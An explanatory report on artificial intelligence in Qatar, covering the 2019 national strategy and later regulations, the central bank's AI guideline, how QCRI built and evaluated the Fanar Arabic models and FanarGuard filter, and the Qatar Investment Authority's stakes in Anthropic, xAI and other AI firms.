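# Artificial intelligence in Qatar: the national strategy, the Fanar Arabic model, and AI investment and diplomacy

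## What did Qatar plan in 2019, and what rules has it made since?

Qatar is a small monarchy on the Arabian Peninsula whose economy depends largely on natural gas exports. It has had a national strategy for artificial intelligence since October 2019. State bodies have since built an Arabic AI model called Fanar, invested in foreign AI companies and issued several guidelines on how organisations in Qatar should use AI. The make-up of the population matters to nearly all of this. When the strategy appeared, Qatar had about 2.5 million residents, only about a tenth of them citizens, and most of the others were there for work.

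A few institutions handle most of Qatar's AI policy, research and investment. The Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), a state-funded laboratory at Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU) in Doha, drafted the strategy and builds Fanar. The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT), which in 2019 was still part of the Ministry of Transport and Communications, leads AI policy. The Qatar Central Bank (QCB) licenses banks, insurers and payment firms. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), the state's sovereign wealth fund, is the parent of Qai, a national AI company. The Government Communications Office announced Qai's creation in *Qatar launches Qai to power its global AI ambitions*.

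### A blueprint written by researchers

*Qatar plots its AI future* (Araz, 2020) reports that the Qatar Center for Artificial Intelligence, a unit of QCRI, released a 16-page blueprint in February 2019. *QCAI releases National AI Strategy for Qatar* (Chauhan) says the blueprint was meant to advise the country's leaders on AI's potential and on a way forward. That autumn, the minister of transport and communications, Jassim Bin Saif Al-Sulaiti, announced at Qatar's largest technology fair that the government had adopted the blueprint as its national strategy (Hamad Bin Khalifa University, 2019). Chauhan dates the adoption to 29 October and Araz to 30 October. The blueprint's conclusion still refers to a "proposed" strategy, and the whole text reads as researchers telling a government what it ought to do.

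The Qatar Center for Artificial Intelligence's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Qatar* gave the country two roles. Qatar should produce world-class AI applications in fields of national interest, and it should be an efficient consumer of AI, with educated citizens and sound laws. Concern about citizens' jobs was behind this. Most Qataris working outside the military and security forces held white-collar jobs, mainly in the public sector. The strategy cited a 2016 labour survey in which 23% of Qatari men in the workforce and 28% of Qatari women did clerical work, which it described as the easiest kind to automate.

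The strategy has six pillars: talent, data access, employment, business, research focus areas and ethics. On talent, its most concrete proposal is fast-track residency for foreign specialists. It also proposes a school curriculum that would teach children, for instance, how to act on a probability and when to reject a machine's recommendation that goes against common sense. On data, it proposes a data strategy office to write sharing guidelines, which the government could make mandatory for its own bodies. On employment, it proposes financial incentives for local businesses that adopt AI. Chauhan's summary of the strategy also includes a government task force on the future of the workforce, but the employment recommendations in the published strategy don't mention one.

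The strategy recommended stable regulation and incentives to persuade AI companies from around the world to incorporate in Qatar. It also recommended that the government adopt AI in its own services early, so that firms dealing with the state would feel they had to keep up. For research, it recommended that Qatar build a system at home rather than buy one when the need is local, when Qatar has an unusual advantage, or when the system is so sensitive that it must stay under local control. Its list of such areas starts with Arabic language processing, the field in which QCRI later built Fanar, followed by national security, precision medicine, transport, food security, and oil and gas. The research section also proposed using the 2022 football World Cup to collect data and try out applications, which was almost the only recommendation with a date.

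The strategy's ethics pillar calls for government guidelines on how explainable different types of AI decisions must be. It also calls for an "AI Ethics and Governance" framework that fits both Qatari social and religious norms and international guidelines. Its example is a system that ranks patients for scarce organ transplants. Using data alone, such a system might judge patients by expected lifespan and so rank them mostly by age.

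Two of the arguments come from Qatar's own circumstances. One concerns wages. Employers in Qatar can bring in low-cost workers from the developing world, so a labour-intensive way of doing a job is often cheaper than an AI system, and a firm that looks only at its present costs will hire the workers. The drafters proposed incentives for this reason. The argument is plausible, but it does not address their worry about clerical jobs. Cheap migrant labour holds back automation in the work that migrants do, but it does not protect a Qatari clerk in a ministry, and neither does a subsidy to private firms. For citizens, the drafters proposed training, and they were encouraged that nearly 40% of economically active Qataris had been to university.

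The other argument concerns data. AI models learn from large datasets, and a country of 2.5 million people generates comparatively little. The drafters concluded that most countries, including Qatar, could not build AI applications fit for export without sharing much more data across borders. They knew of no multilateral scheme for this, so they urged Qatar to found one for countries with small populations. Araz pointed to a regional precedent of sorts, a 2018 agreement on AI between the United Arab Emirates and India. Yet the drafters also wanted "strict data-residency requirements", which keep data inside the country, and close state control over the release of Qatar's genome data. A government can hold both positions if it decides which data may leave the country, but the strategy does not settle which data that would be.

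The strategy also contains no budget, timetable or numerical targets. It recommends estimating how many trained people the country would need, but gives no estimate itself. The missing budget is probably the more serious omission. Araz noted that research and development spending was about half a percent of GDP in a 2015 survey, and thought Qatar was unlikely to attract top researchers away from American and European universities. Without targets, nobody can show that the strategy has succeeded or failed, only which of its recommendations have been carried out. This is easiest to check for the ethics pillar, which mostly called for documents.

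### Committees, principles and a law still to come

Cabinet Decision No. 10 of 2021 created the Artificial Intelligence Committee, which sits under MCIT and includes representatives of ministries and other state bodies. According to MCIT's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* page, its members oversee the strategy's execution, coordinate AI projects across government and prepare periodic progress reports. The ministry's public list, *Policies and reports*, includes the 2019 strategy but no progress report on it.

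Four years after the strategy, the Global Institute for Strategic Research said in *A Governance Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Qatar* (2023) that the country still urgently needed a structure to regulate how people deploy and use AI. The National Cyber Security Agency acted first, issuing guidelines on adopting AI securely in February 2024. According to Al-Khalifa's *FALQs*, a legal guide for the US Library of Congress, the guidelines encourage organisations to manage AI risks continuously and keep people in effective control of high-impact systems, and they give special attention to threats from generative AI. The guidelines are advisory, and organisations may use their own discretion in choosing controls, according to Mondaq's *The National Cyber Security Agency launches guidelines for safe artificial intelligence use*.

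MCIT followed with two sets of ethical principles, one for those who develop and deploy AI and one for those who use it. Qatar News Agency's *MCIT outlines efforts to establish regulatory ethical frameworks for AI use* (May 2025) described both as recent. The principles include human oversight, transparency, fairness, privacy and security. *Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Qatar*, by the Qatari law firm Al Ansari Associate, calls the development and deployment principles non-binding, though the firm expects that they may form the basis of later obligations. The firm and Al-Khalifa, who describes the cyber security guidelines, both present explainability as a general principle. Neither mentions a standard that varies with the kind of decision, which the drafters had asked for in 2019.

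The binding law, Law No. 13 of 2016 on personal data privacy, predates the strategy. It applies to AI systems only when they process personal data. According to Al Ansari Associate, it requires a lawful basis for processing, notice to the people concerned, security measures and notification of breaches, and it restricts transfers abroad.

Some regulators and courts have also worked on AI rules for their own fields. Sultan Al-Abdulla & Partners' *The Qatar Financial Markets Authority Announces Draft Regulations On Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) reported that the markets regulator was planning draft rules. The court of the Qatar Financial Centre, a business zone with its own commercial courts, took a relaxed approach in its *Practice Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It welcomed AI in litigation as a way to cut costs, warned of invented content and faulty citations, and reminded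 lawyers that all their professional duties still apply in full when they use it.

MCIT has promoted AI inside government through its GovAI programme, part of the Digital Agenda 2030, the state's wider plan for digital transformation. At a summit in Doha in December 2025, the ministry exhibited more than 20 projects from over 14 public and private institutions, according to MCIT's *GovAI Program* page. The count doesn't show how many of these systems civil servants or citizens use every day, or whether services improved.

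In September 2025 the Cabinet approved a draft resolution to set up a National Center for Artificial Intelligence within MCIT, according to The Peninsula's *Qatar Cabinet approves draft resolution establishing National Center for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In December the ministry released a draft National AI Policy for public comment, which may supplement or replace the 2019 strategy. *MCIT unveils national policies to advance digital economy* (Johnson, 2025) lists the policy's five pillars as digital infrastructure, data, human capabilities, institutional capabilities and AI governance. A companion draft would create a national framework for regulatory sandboxes, where firms test new products under a regulator's supervision.

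An AI-generated digest, GCC LexAI's *National AI Policy Executive Summary* (2025), adds that the policy would classify AI systems by risk and exempt institutions dealing with national security. If that is accurate, the policy would not cover much of a field where the 2019 drafters most wanted Qatar to build its own systems. MCIT's list of policies, dated only by a 2025 copyright line, marks the new policy as "upcoming". Individual agencies are also making their own plans. The customs authority launched one in November 2026, according to The Peninsula's *General Authority of Customs launches Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2027-2030* (2026).

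The Shura Council, Qatar's legislative assembly, debated AI governance on 27 April 2026. Members worried about biased algorithms, intellectual property, legal liability for harm and reliance on foreign technology, and they complained that lawmaking was falling behind the technology. They then sent the motion to the committee for health, general services and the environment for study. The title of the Shura Council (2026) notice mentions "draft legislation", but the bill that went to committee that day dealt with voluntary work. *Qatar's Shura Council mulls next steps for future AI legislation* (Middle East AI News) confirmed that no draft law on AI existed at that point. Three months later, *Qatar's strategic AI blueprint sparks competitive edge* (Alagos, 2026) summarised an industry report that forecast formal regulation in 2026 or 2027.

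### The central bank's rules for financial firms

Finance is the only sector where a Qatari regulator has gone well beyond principles. In May 2024 the governor of Qatar Central Bank (QCB), Sheikh Bandar bin Mohamed bin Saoud al-Thani, said that the bank had sent draft AI guidelines to financial institutions for comment and that a broader framework for data, AI and risk modelling might follow, according to Gulf Times' *QCB plans to issue first guidelines on how to adapt AI* (2024). QCB issued the guideline on 4 September. The bank's statement, carried in Qatar News Agency's *Qatar Central Bank Issues Artificial Intelligence Guideline*, was mostly about faster service, lower costs and competitiveness, but the guideline itself is stricter than that suggests.

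According to Digital Policy Alert's *Qatar* entry, the guideline covers every QCB-licensed firm that develops, buys or outsources an AI system. Each firm must have an AI strategy, review it periodically, and put a new or existing body in charge of AI. The board and senior management are responsible for the results of the firm's AI systems, including decisions they make on the firm's behalf, and the firm cannot shift that responsibility to a supplier. A firm that wants an exemption from any requirement must apply formally to QCB.

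A firm's obligations then depend largely on whether a system counts as "high-risk". Al-Khalifa quotes the definition, which covers a system with the potential to cause "significant negative impact to an entity's operations or financial system". A firm must get QCB's approval before it signs a contract to buy, license or outsource such a system. It also needs approval before certain launches and before any material change to an existing system. It must tell QCB what criteria it used to decide whether a contract was high-risk, which makes it harder to understate a system's risk without QCB noticing.

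Suppose a bank wants to buy a credit-scoring model, which uses an applicant's records to estimate how likely they are to repay a loan. Once the bank has its strategy and oversight body in place, it assesses the risk. If it would use the model for most of its consumer lending, a bad model could lead to many defaults, so the bank would probably have to treat it as high-risk. The bank then investigates the vendor and takes the contract to Qatar Central Bank (QCB) before signing. QCB may first send the model to a sandbox for further testing, according to Pinsent Masons' *Qatar Central Bank issues guidelines to ensure ethical use of AI*.

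The launch may need a second approval, but published accounts differ on when. Pinsent Masons, an international law firm, says any new AI system needs approval before launch. Al-Khalifa says a firm needs approval if it launches a system "as a provider", which might not include a bank that bought its model from somebody else. Digital Policy Alert mentions approval before deployment only for high-risk systems.

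The bank also needs a protocol for human oversight before the model scores anyone. In practice that would mean deciding who reviews the scores and who may overrule them. The bank enters the model in a register of all its AI systems, with details of the provider, the risks and the impact assessment, and sends this information to QCB every year and whenever QCB asks.

The bank must also tell applicants that they are dealing with an AI system, how it may affect them and what its limits are, and it must obtain their explicit consent to the risks before it provides the service. Saleh, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, add that customers should learn the reasoning behind a decision, and that a system may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. That last condition could limit what lenders collect. In Oxford Business Group's *Emerging trends* interview,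 the head of Qatar's credit bureau, Sheikha Maryam Al Thani, said that another QCB regulation pushes lenders to include sources such as utility payments in their credit assessments. The bank in the example would have to be able to explain why it needs an applicant's electricity bills. If it later changes the model materially, it must go back to QCB.

The weak point of QCB's guideline is that it defines high risk by harm to the firm and the financial system. A model that wrongly rejected applicants of one nationality might not damage a bank's balance sheet. The European Union's AI Act bases its rules on how AI is used rather than on the firm, and Al Ansari Associate lists financial services among the areas where the Act imposes extensive duties. Under QCB's guideline, a rejected applicant has to rely on notice, explanation and consent, and consent offers little protection to someone whose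 alternative is no loan. At the December 2025 summit, a speaker went further and called for independent review and ways to contest AI-based decisions, according to Qatar News Agency's *World Summit AI Ministry of Communications highlights importance of public private sectors* (2025). Neither Al-Khalifa nor Pinsent Masons lists a right to contest among QCB's requirements.

Sources differ on how binding these rules are. *Comparative analysis of AI regulation for fintech cybersecurity and privacy* (Saqib and Amin, 2026) compared Qatar with the EU and found that Qatar's guidelines were flexible, non-binding and without enforcement mechanisms. That description fits the documents from MCIT and the cyber security agency, but it fits QCB's guideline less well. The legal summaries describe mandatory approvals. They mention no fines, but QCB both grants the approvals and licenses the firms, so few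 banks would treat its instructions as optional.

Saqib and Amin acknowledge why Qatar has kept its rules light. It is a small state with large ambitions for reform, and it wants to attract start-ups. Shura Council members broadly agreed that regulation should be proportionate and leave room for innovation. According to the report that Alagos summarised, the present arrangement is good for business because one ministry coordinates, the rules are clear, and companies avoid the patchwork of demands they meet elsewhere. The report also describes QCB's rules as the most operationally specific for finance in the Gulf Cooperation Council, the bloc of six Gulf monarchies. However, it is a playbook for employers on training their staff in AI, so it is likely to be somewhat enthusiastic.

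Three legal scholars at Qatar University, Jon Truby, Rafael Brown and Andrew Dahdal, have argued the opposite for finance. In an article that Gulf Times reported, they said that regulators should act before any financial harm occurs, and that this is the best way to keep innovation going. The governor of QCB similarly argued in 2024 that regulation would help institutions adopt AI.

Saqib and Amin's proposal lies between the two. They would make rules legally binding only for high-risk uses, set up a central AI governance unit and let firms experiment in sandboxes. The new National Center may turn out to be such a unit, and MCIT has drafted a sandbox policy. Binding rules for high-risk uses would make the most difference outside finance. At the time of the Shura Council's debate, a hospital buying a diagnostic model or an employer using AI to screen job applicants had to obey the 2016 data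 law but could treat the state's AI principles as advice.

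## What is Fanar, who built it, and how well does it perform?

Fanar is a group of AI models for Arabic and English that answer questions, translate, transcribe speech and produce images. The name means "lighthouse". QCRI built it, and its field was first on the 2019 strategy's list of what Qatar should develop at home. People can use it through a website, a mobile app or an interface for programmers.

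### The institute and its backers

QCRI is part of HBKU, which belongs to Qatar Foundation. The foundation's Education City campus in Doha also houses the national library, one of Fanar's text suppliers. More than 100 engineers and researchers work at QCRI, according to Qatar News Agency's *New Fanar Platform Aims to Develop Sovereign AI Models*, though their work also covers cyber security, health care and education. The main paper on the current version, *Fanar 2.0* by Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), has 36 authors. *Fanar 2.0* gives the project's resources in chips rather than money. QCRI had 256 Nvidia H100s, a small fraction of what the leading AI companies use.

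Fanar began as a research project at QCRI, and MCIT later adopted and sponsored it, according to HBKU. The prime minister launched the first version in December 2024. Five national institutions contribute text: the national library, Qatar University, the broadcaster Al Jazeera, the Ministry of Endowments and Islamic Affairs, and the Arab Center for Research and Policy Studies. Google Cloud was a foreign technology provider for the first version, according to Middle East AI News' *Qatar announces Fanar 2.0 Arabic AI model* (2025).

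### Why Arabic is hard, and what QCRI tried first

A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on numbers called parameters, which training adjusts to improve the predictions. A "7B" model has seven billion parameters. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and usually report the percentage that each model gets right.

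Language models need a great deal of text, and there is little Arabic text online. More than 400 million people speak Arabic, yet it makes up about 0.5% of the text on the web, against 46% for English. *Fanar: An Arabic-Centric Multimodal Generative AI Platform* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) explains that the structure of Arabic makes the shortage worse. Most words are formed by fitting a root of three consonants into a pattern. Words from the root k-t-b, for example, include *kitab* (book), *kutub* (books) and *katib* (writer). Because each root produces many forms, each form appears less often in text than an English word would. Writers also usually leave out short vowels, which makes many words ambiguous. Formal documents and news use Modern Standard Arabic, which is nobody's native language. At home and on social media, people use dialects, which have no standard spelling and which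 speakers from other regions may not understand.

QCRI's first version, Fanar 1.0, had two language models. QCRI trained the 7B Fanar Star from scratch on nearly a trillion tokens, of which 40% were Arabic, 50% English and 10% computer code. It built the 9B Fanar Prime by further training Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model (one whose trained parameters anyone may download and adapt), on the same text. HBKU's launch announcement credited Fanar with "over a trillion Arabic phonetic segments", which looks like a garbled version of the trillion tokens, most of which weren't Arabic. QCRI concluded that starting from an existing model gives a large head start and that the quality of the text then matters more than the quantity, and it did not train the next version from scratch.

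### How QCRI built Fanar 2.0

QCRI launched Fanar 2.0 in December 2025. Its main model, Fanar-27B, starts from Google's Gemma-3-27B. Abbas and colleagues estimated that training a competitive model of this size from scratch would take between 10^23 and 10^24 calculations, far more than they had the resources for. Continual pre-training, or training the existing model further on new text, took about 75,000 chip-hours, equivalent to twelve days on all 256 chips.

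The team prepared three "recipes" of text. The first had about 50 billion tokens of hand-picked material, 45% Arabic, 45% English and 10% code. The second had 70 billion and added web pages chosen for their educational value. The third had 30 billion, mainly English educational pages and Arabic translations from QCRI's translation system. The team followed each recipe with a short stage called annealing, in which the adjustments to the parameters shrink steadily to zero.

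QCRI's extra training improved Gemma's Arabic benchmark scores only after annealing. Gemma averaged 63.3% on a set of these benchmarks before the extra training, and 63.3%, 61.1% and 57.3% after the three recipes. Annealing raised all three scores to around 65%.

QCRI then merged three saved versions of the model, known as checkpoints, by taking a weighted average of each parameter:

Fanar-27B (base) = 0.6 × recipe 1 (annealed) + 0.2 × recipe 2 (annealed) + 0.2 × recipe 3 (not annealed)

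If a parameter had the values 1, 2 and 3 in the three checkpoints, its merged value would be 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.6. The team found by trial that the third checkpoint worked better in the mixture without annealing, although it was the weakest in Arabic on its own. The merged model averaged 66.6% in Arabic, 3.3 points above Gemma, and its English score hardly changed.

QCRI says Fanar 2.0 needed only about 120 billion training tokens, an eighth of what Fanar 1.0 used. The training stages behind the merged model add up to about 166 billion, perhaps because the recipes share some text that is counted more than once. Either figure makes Fanar 2.0's training look more efficient than it was, because the model builds on Gemma, which Google had already trained on trillions of tokens.

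A model at this stage can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. QCRI fine-tuned it on about four million examples of prompts with good responses, then on long conversations, and then on a smaller set to restore its performance on short tasks, which the long conversations had worsened. QCRI then used preference training on 280,000 pairs of responses, each with a better and a worse response to the same prompt, to make the better one more probable relative to the other. For cultural topics, it used models without safety training to write the worse responses. QCRI produced the final model with a second merge, of three fine-tuned checkpoints.

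Fanar-27B can also write out its reasoning in Arabic before it answers. To teach it to do this, QCRI gave translated mathematics problems to Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, inserted an Arabic opening phrase so they would continue in Arabic, and kept only the solutions with correct answers. To reduce invented facts, the team looked for questions that an early version got completely wrong and trained the model to answer them with "I don't know".

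### Who decides what is culturally aligned?

FanarGuard is a 4B model that checks the platform's inputs and outputs. It rates each response from 1 to 5 for harmlessness and separately for cultural alignment. QCRI's examples of safe but culturally misaligned responses include a recipe for a Caribbean cake soaked in rum and advice assuring a user whose parents disapprove of their lifestyle that it is fine to keep a distance.

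To set the standard in *FanarGuard*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) started from responses that Fanar's users had flagged as contrary to Arab norms, sorted them into themes and added more topics. The final list includes polygamy, male guardianship, apostasy, secularism, abortion and homosexuality. Language models wrote questions on these topics and other models answered them. Four models then rated the answers using QCRI's instructions, and the lowest rating became the cultural score. Two of these four models came from Alibaba, one from Google and one from the Canadian company Cohere.

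The scores depend heavily on the grading instructions, under which a response that "balances conflicting values without clear deference to regional norms" gets only 3 out of 5. An even-handed answer about male guardianship would therefore lose marks.

To test the filter, three bilingual annotators rated 1,448 responses. FanarGuard's ratings differed from the annotators' average by 0.79 points, while each annotator differed from the average of the other two by 0.80. Fatehkia and colleagues conclude that the filter agrees with people better than people agree with each other. The comparison slightly favours the filter, because an average of three people's ratings varies less than an average of two. The annotators did better on a statistical measure of consistency, scoring 0.64 to the filter's 0.54.

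In practice, QCRI's engineers decide what counts as aligned, drawing on user complaints, four foreign models and, at the testing stage, three annotators. Fatehkia and colleagues acknowledge that so few annotators, with their particular regional backgrounds, may not represent Arab opinion. They also chose not to model differences between Arab societies. This is a serious gap for a platform meant to serve the whole Arab world, because Arab countries differ on matters such as polygamy, which Tunisia banned in 1956 and Qatar permits.

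The evidence that FanarGuard works as an ordinary safety filter is stronger. WildGuard, a leading English-language filter, scored 0.86 out of 1 on English safety benchmarks but only 0.57 on Arabic translations of them, while FanarGuard scored 0.83 in English and 0.82 in Arabic.

### Answering religious questions

Language models often misquote scripture or invent sources for it. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate system for questions about Islam, built to prevent this. The system sorts each question into one of nine types and sends it to a suitable tool. A request for a Quranic verse goes to a database that returns the exact text. A question of religious law goes to a search engine, and the answer cites the documents it finds. Calculators with fixed rules work out inheritance and zakat, the alms that Muslims owe on their wealth.

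A calculator helps with inheritance because a language model can easily get the division wrong. Suppose a woman dies, leaving a husband, who is due one half of her estate, and two full sisters, who are due two thirds between them. These shares add up to seven sixths, so Islamic law reduces them in proportion, to three sevenths for the husband and four sevenths for the sisters. The calculator covers only Sunni law, and where Sunni schools disagree, it shows the alternative divisions side by side, which is more open about disagreement than FanarGuard's single score.

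Across five benchmarks, Fanar-Sadiq averaged 76.5%, close to OpenAI's GPT-5 (77.1%) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (79.6%) and far above Fanar-27B without the tools (62.4%). It beat both rivals on open-ended questions that test for invented answers, scoring 65.4% to Gemini's 56.6%. It fell furthest behind them on inheritance, with 72.2% to Gemini's 94.5%. The developers suspect the system often computes the right shares but then picks the wrong multiple-choice option.

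### How good is the main model?

QCRI's headline result is a rise from 67.4% to 74.7% on ArabicMMLU, a test of general knowledge in Arabic, but this compares a 9B model with Fanar-27B, which is three times the size. Google's instruction-tuned Gemma-3-27B is a better comparison because it starts from the same base as Fanar-27B. QCRI's table also includes Karnak, a 40B Egyptian model. QCRI ran all these tests itself.

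| Test | Fanar 1.0 (9B) | Fanar 2.0 (27B) | Gemma 3 (27B) | Karnak (40B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU, general knowledge | 67.4 | 74.7 | 72.2 | 81.2 |
| MMMLU, Arabic part | 58.3 | 67.4 | 67.7 | 77.8 |
| Belebele, dialects | 83.3 | 86.8 | 85.5 | 85.3 |
| QCRI's cultural alignment test | 3.86 | 4.32 | 3.34 | 3.26 |
| MMLU, general knowledge in English | 71.3 | 78.9 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| AIME24, mathematics | – | 23.3 | 40.0 | 20.0 |
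| Safety, overall | – | 72.6 | 70.5 | 68.7 |
| Safety and alignment | – | 86.5 | 92.8 | 90.5 |

Gemma accounts for about two thirds of the improvement on ArabicMMLU. QCRI's work adds about 2.5 points on that test and nothing on the Arabic part of MMMLU. Karnak, which is based on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, scores much higher on both.

Fanar's clearest lead is on a test of cultural alignment, but QCRI designed that test and ran it after each stage of training to guide its decisions, so one would expect Fanar to do well on it. On ACVA, a public test of Arab cultural values, Fanar still comes first, but by a smaller margin over Gemma (82.7 to 80.2). Its results on the Arabic language are mixed. It has the best dialect score of the ten models QCRI compared, but ALLaM, a Saudi model with only 7B parameters, beats it on Arabic grammar by 51.3 to 46.9.

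Specialisation seems to have made Fanar weaker at mathematics. It trails Gemma by five problems on AIME24, which has only 30, but it also trails on the much larger MATH500, by 81.0 to 88.6.

Fanar's overall safety score is higher than Gemma's mostly because Fanar is better at avoiding bias and resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. On the test's "safety and alignment" section, it scored lowest of the nine models compared. Abbas and colleagues nonetheless cite that score as a sign of strong safeguards. The FanarGuard filter may catch some of the harmful responses on the live platform, but an organisation that ran the model without it would not have that protection.

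Some of Fanar's specialised models do much better than the main one, Fanar-27B. When two linguists rated computer-written verse for poetic quality, Fanar-27B scored 0.8 out of 10. Fanar-Diwan, a small model trained on classical poetry, scored 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5.7.

### Is Fanar sovereign?

QCRI used other companies' models to develop Fanar 2.0, according to its own paper, though it says that it designed, built and operates every part of the system "with no dependency on external AI providers". The main model and FanarGuard are based on Google's Gemma, the image-understanding model on Alibaba's Qwen, and the translation model on Meta's Llama. Alibaba's models also generated the reasoning examples. Gemini, one of Google's closed commercial models, labelled images for training, and GPT-4o was among the models that scored QCRI's synthetic training data.

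Abbas and colleagues reply that the running platform includes no closed model, and that the closed models they used have "no influence on the inference-time behaviour of the platform". Fanar can answer questions without OpenAI, but a closed model that labels or selects training data does influence how the model trained on that data behaves.

They have a better defence of the open-weight models, which they call "an enabler of sovereignty" for teams without the computing power of the largest companies. Once QCRI has downloaded Gemma, it can run and retrain its copy on its own machines, and Google does not see what users type. This gives Qatar control over how Fanar operates, but not the ability to build such a model alone. QCRI's next improvement could depend on whether foreign companies keep publishing strong models.

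In a narrower argument, QCRI's director, Ahmed Elmagarmid, told Qatar News Agency that some global models may be more powerful, but that Fanar lets organisations keep their data in a closed environment. That is an advantage over models that companies offer only through their own servers, but not over Gemma or Qwen, which a ministry could also run in its own building. The claim that holds up best is a modest one in HBKU's *Fanar 2.0 strengthens Arabic-language AI through deeper intelligence and advanced bilingual reasoning*, that local experts lead the platform's development and oversight.

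### Users, rivals and the next version

The best usage figures are for Fanar-Sadiq, which received about 1.9 million requests (not unique users) in less than a year. Users rated 6,441 responses and liked 77% of those. Two large Islamic websites, IslamWeb and IslamOnline, have built the system into their services, so some users may never have visited Fanar's own site.

Qatar's neighbours have newer models than Fanar. According to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026), in September 2026 the Saudi state-owned company Humain announced humain-m3, an Arabic model it had commissioned from the Chinese developer MiniMax. *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) reported that in October the United Arab Emirates unveiled Jais 3, built by an Abu Dhabi university and the company Inception42. QCRI's published comparisons predate both models but include the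 70B version of Jais 2, which already led Fanar on ArabicMMLU, 79.0 to 74.7. On sovereignty, Qatar falls between the two countries. It adapts foreign models itself, whereas Jais 2's developers trained theirs from scratch and Humain commissioned its model from abroad.

Elmagarmid said at the 2025 launch that Fanar 3.0 would come out in December 2026, according to Middle East AI News. QCRI plans to train it from scratch, with a design that uses only some of the model's parameters for each token, which reduces the computing needed to run a large model. Training from scratch would remove the dependence on Google's base model, but it would also take much more Arabic text than QCRI has collected so far and much more computing than twelve days on 256 chips.

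## Which AI companies does Qatar's wealth fund own, and what does it gain?

QIA, the state's wealth fund, was buying into the companies that build the most powerful AI models while QCRI was adapting foreign models to make Fanar. Its best-known AI holdings are minority stakes in Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. QIA's subsidiary Qai invests in data centres.

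### The fund and what it buys

QIA invests the state's surplus income, most of which comes from gas. The state owns the fund and the emir appoints its board. Its chief executive, Mohammed Al Sowaidi, said in Al-Arab's *الرئيس التنفيذي لجهاز قطر للاستثمار* (2026) that its purpose is to preserve and increase the state's wealth for future generations. The fund manages more than $580 billion, according to Darasha. Sergie reported in *Qatar Investment Authority consolidates domestic portfolio* (2026) that the fund moved its domestic companies into a new division, Doha Investment, in September 2026. The division will hold more than 40 firms.

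QIA bought most of its AI stakes in private funding rounds, in which a company sells new shares to a group of investors at an agreed price. That price multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones, is the "post-money" valuation. When Anthropic raised $13 billion at a post-money valuation of $183 billion, the investors in that round together got about 7% of the company. An investor who put in $100 million got about 0.05%.

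A minority investor mainly gets a claim on the company's future value. Large investors sometimes negotiate a board seat or the right to buy more shares later, but small ones usually get no seat or veto. Shares don't entitle their owner to a model's parameters or training code.

### Three rounds of Anthropic

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reported that Anthropic named QIA as a "significant" investor in its $13 billion round of September 2025. Until then, Anthropic had not sought money from Middle Eastern sovereign funds. QIA (2026) stated that it invested again in February 2026, when Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. In May, QIA joined a third round, which raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and presented its participation as proof of a long-term commitment (QIA, 2026).

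These sums are the totals from all investors. QIA did not disclose its own contribution in either of its 2026 statements, and neither lists it among the lead investors. In a $13 billion round, "significant" could describe almost any amount.

Even without that figure, one can roughly estimate the return on QIA's first investment. Anthropic's valuation rose more than fivefold between September 2025 and May 2026, but part of the increase was cash from new investors. Excluding that cash, each old share was worth about 4.5 times as much, so a $100 million stake bought in September 2025 would have been worth around $450 million, or a little less if Anthropic had also issued shares to its staff.

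Anthropic then sold shares to the public in November 2026. Arab News' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and $88.91 on the next.

A company that sells shares to the public has to publish far more about its owners, but a small investor can still go unnamed. US rules require the company to name anyone who holds more than 5% of a class of voting shares, and QIA may well hold less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives ownership percentages from the final prospectus for Amazon (14.6%) and Google (13.4%), but none for QIA. Unless the size of its stake is published, outsiders cannot calculate QIA's profit.

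According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's seven co-founders jointly control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Holders of ordinary Class A shares have the other 49.9%. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board, which Zinner puts at four of the seven directors. The general vote elects the other three. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have no general vote. Anthropic says that Class N holders are mainly business partners, so QIA, a financial investor, probably holds Class A shares. If QIA owned 1% of the Class A shares, it would have about 0.5% of the vote for those three seats, which the founders can fill on their own.

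### The other holdings

QIA's only disclosed amount in the table below is for a data-centre venture with Blue Owl Capital, an American investment firm.

| Date | Company | Round total | Company's valuation | QIA's disclosed amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion | – |
| September 2025 | xAI | $10 billion | $200 billion | – |
| September 2025 | Blue Owl data-centre venture | – | – | About $1 billion |
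| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion | – |
| February 2026 | SambaNova | – | $2 billion | – |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion | – |
| July 2026 | SambaNova | $1 billion | $11 billion | – |

The xAI and Blue Owl figures come from Bloomberg Law's *Blue Owl, xAI Bets Boost Qatar Fund's $500 Billion US Pledge* (2025). QIA's connection with Musk predates xAI. Mascarenhas and Victor recalled in *Qatar's Hamas Ties Could Thwart $475 Billion Investing Ambition* that the fund helped finance his takeover of Twitter. xAI later absorbed Twitter, and Musk's SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares in February 2026 and has since gone public. Unless QIA has sold, its xAI investment is now a stake in SpaceX, which also launches rockets and runs a satellite network.

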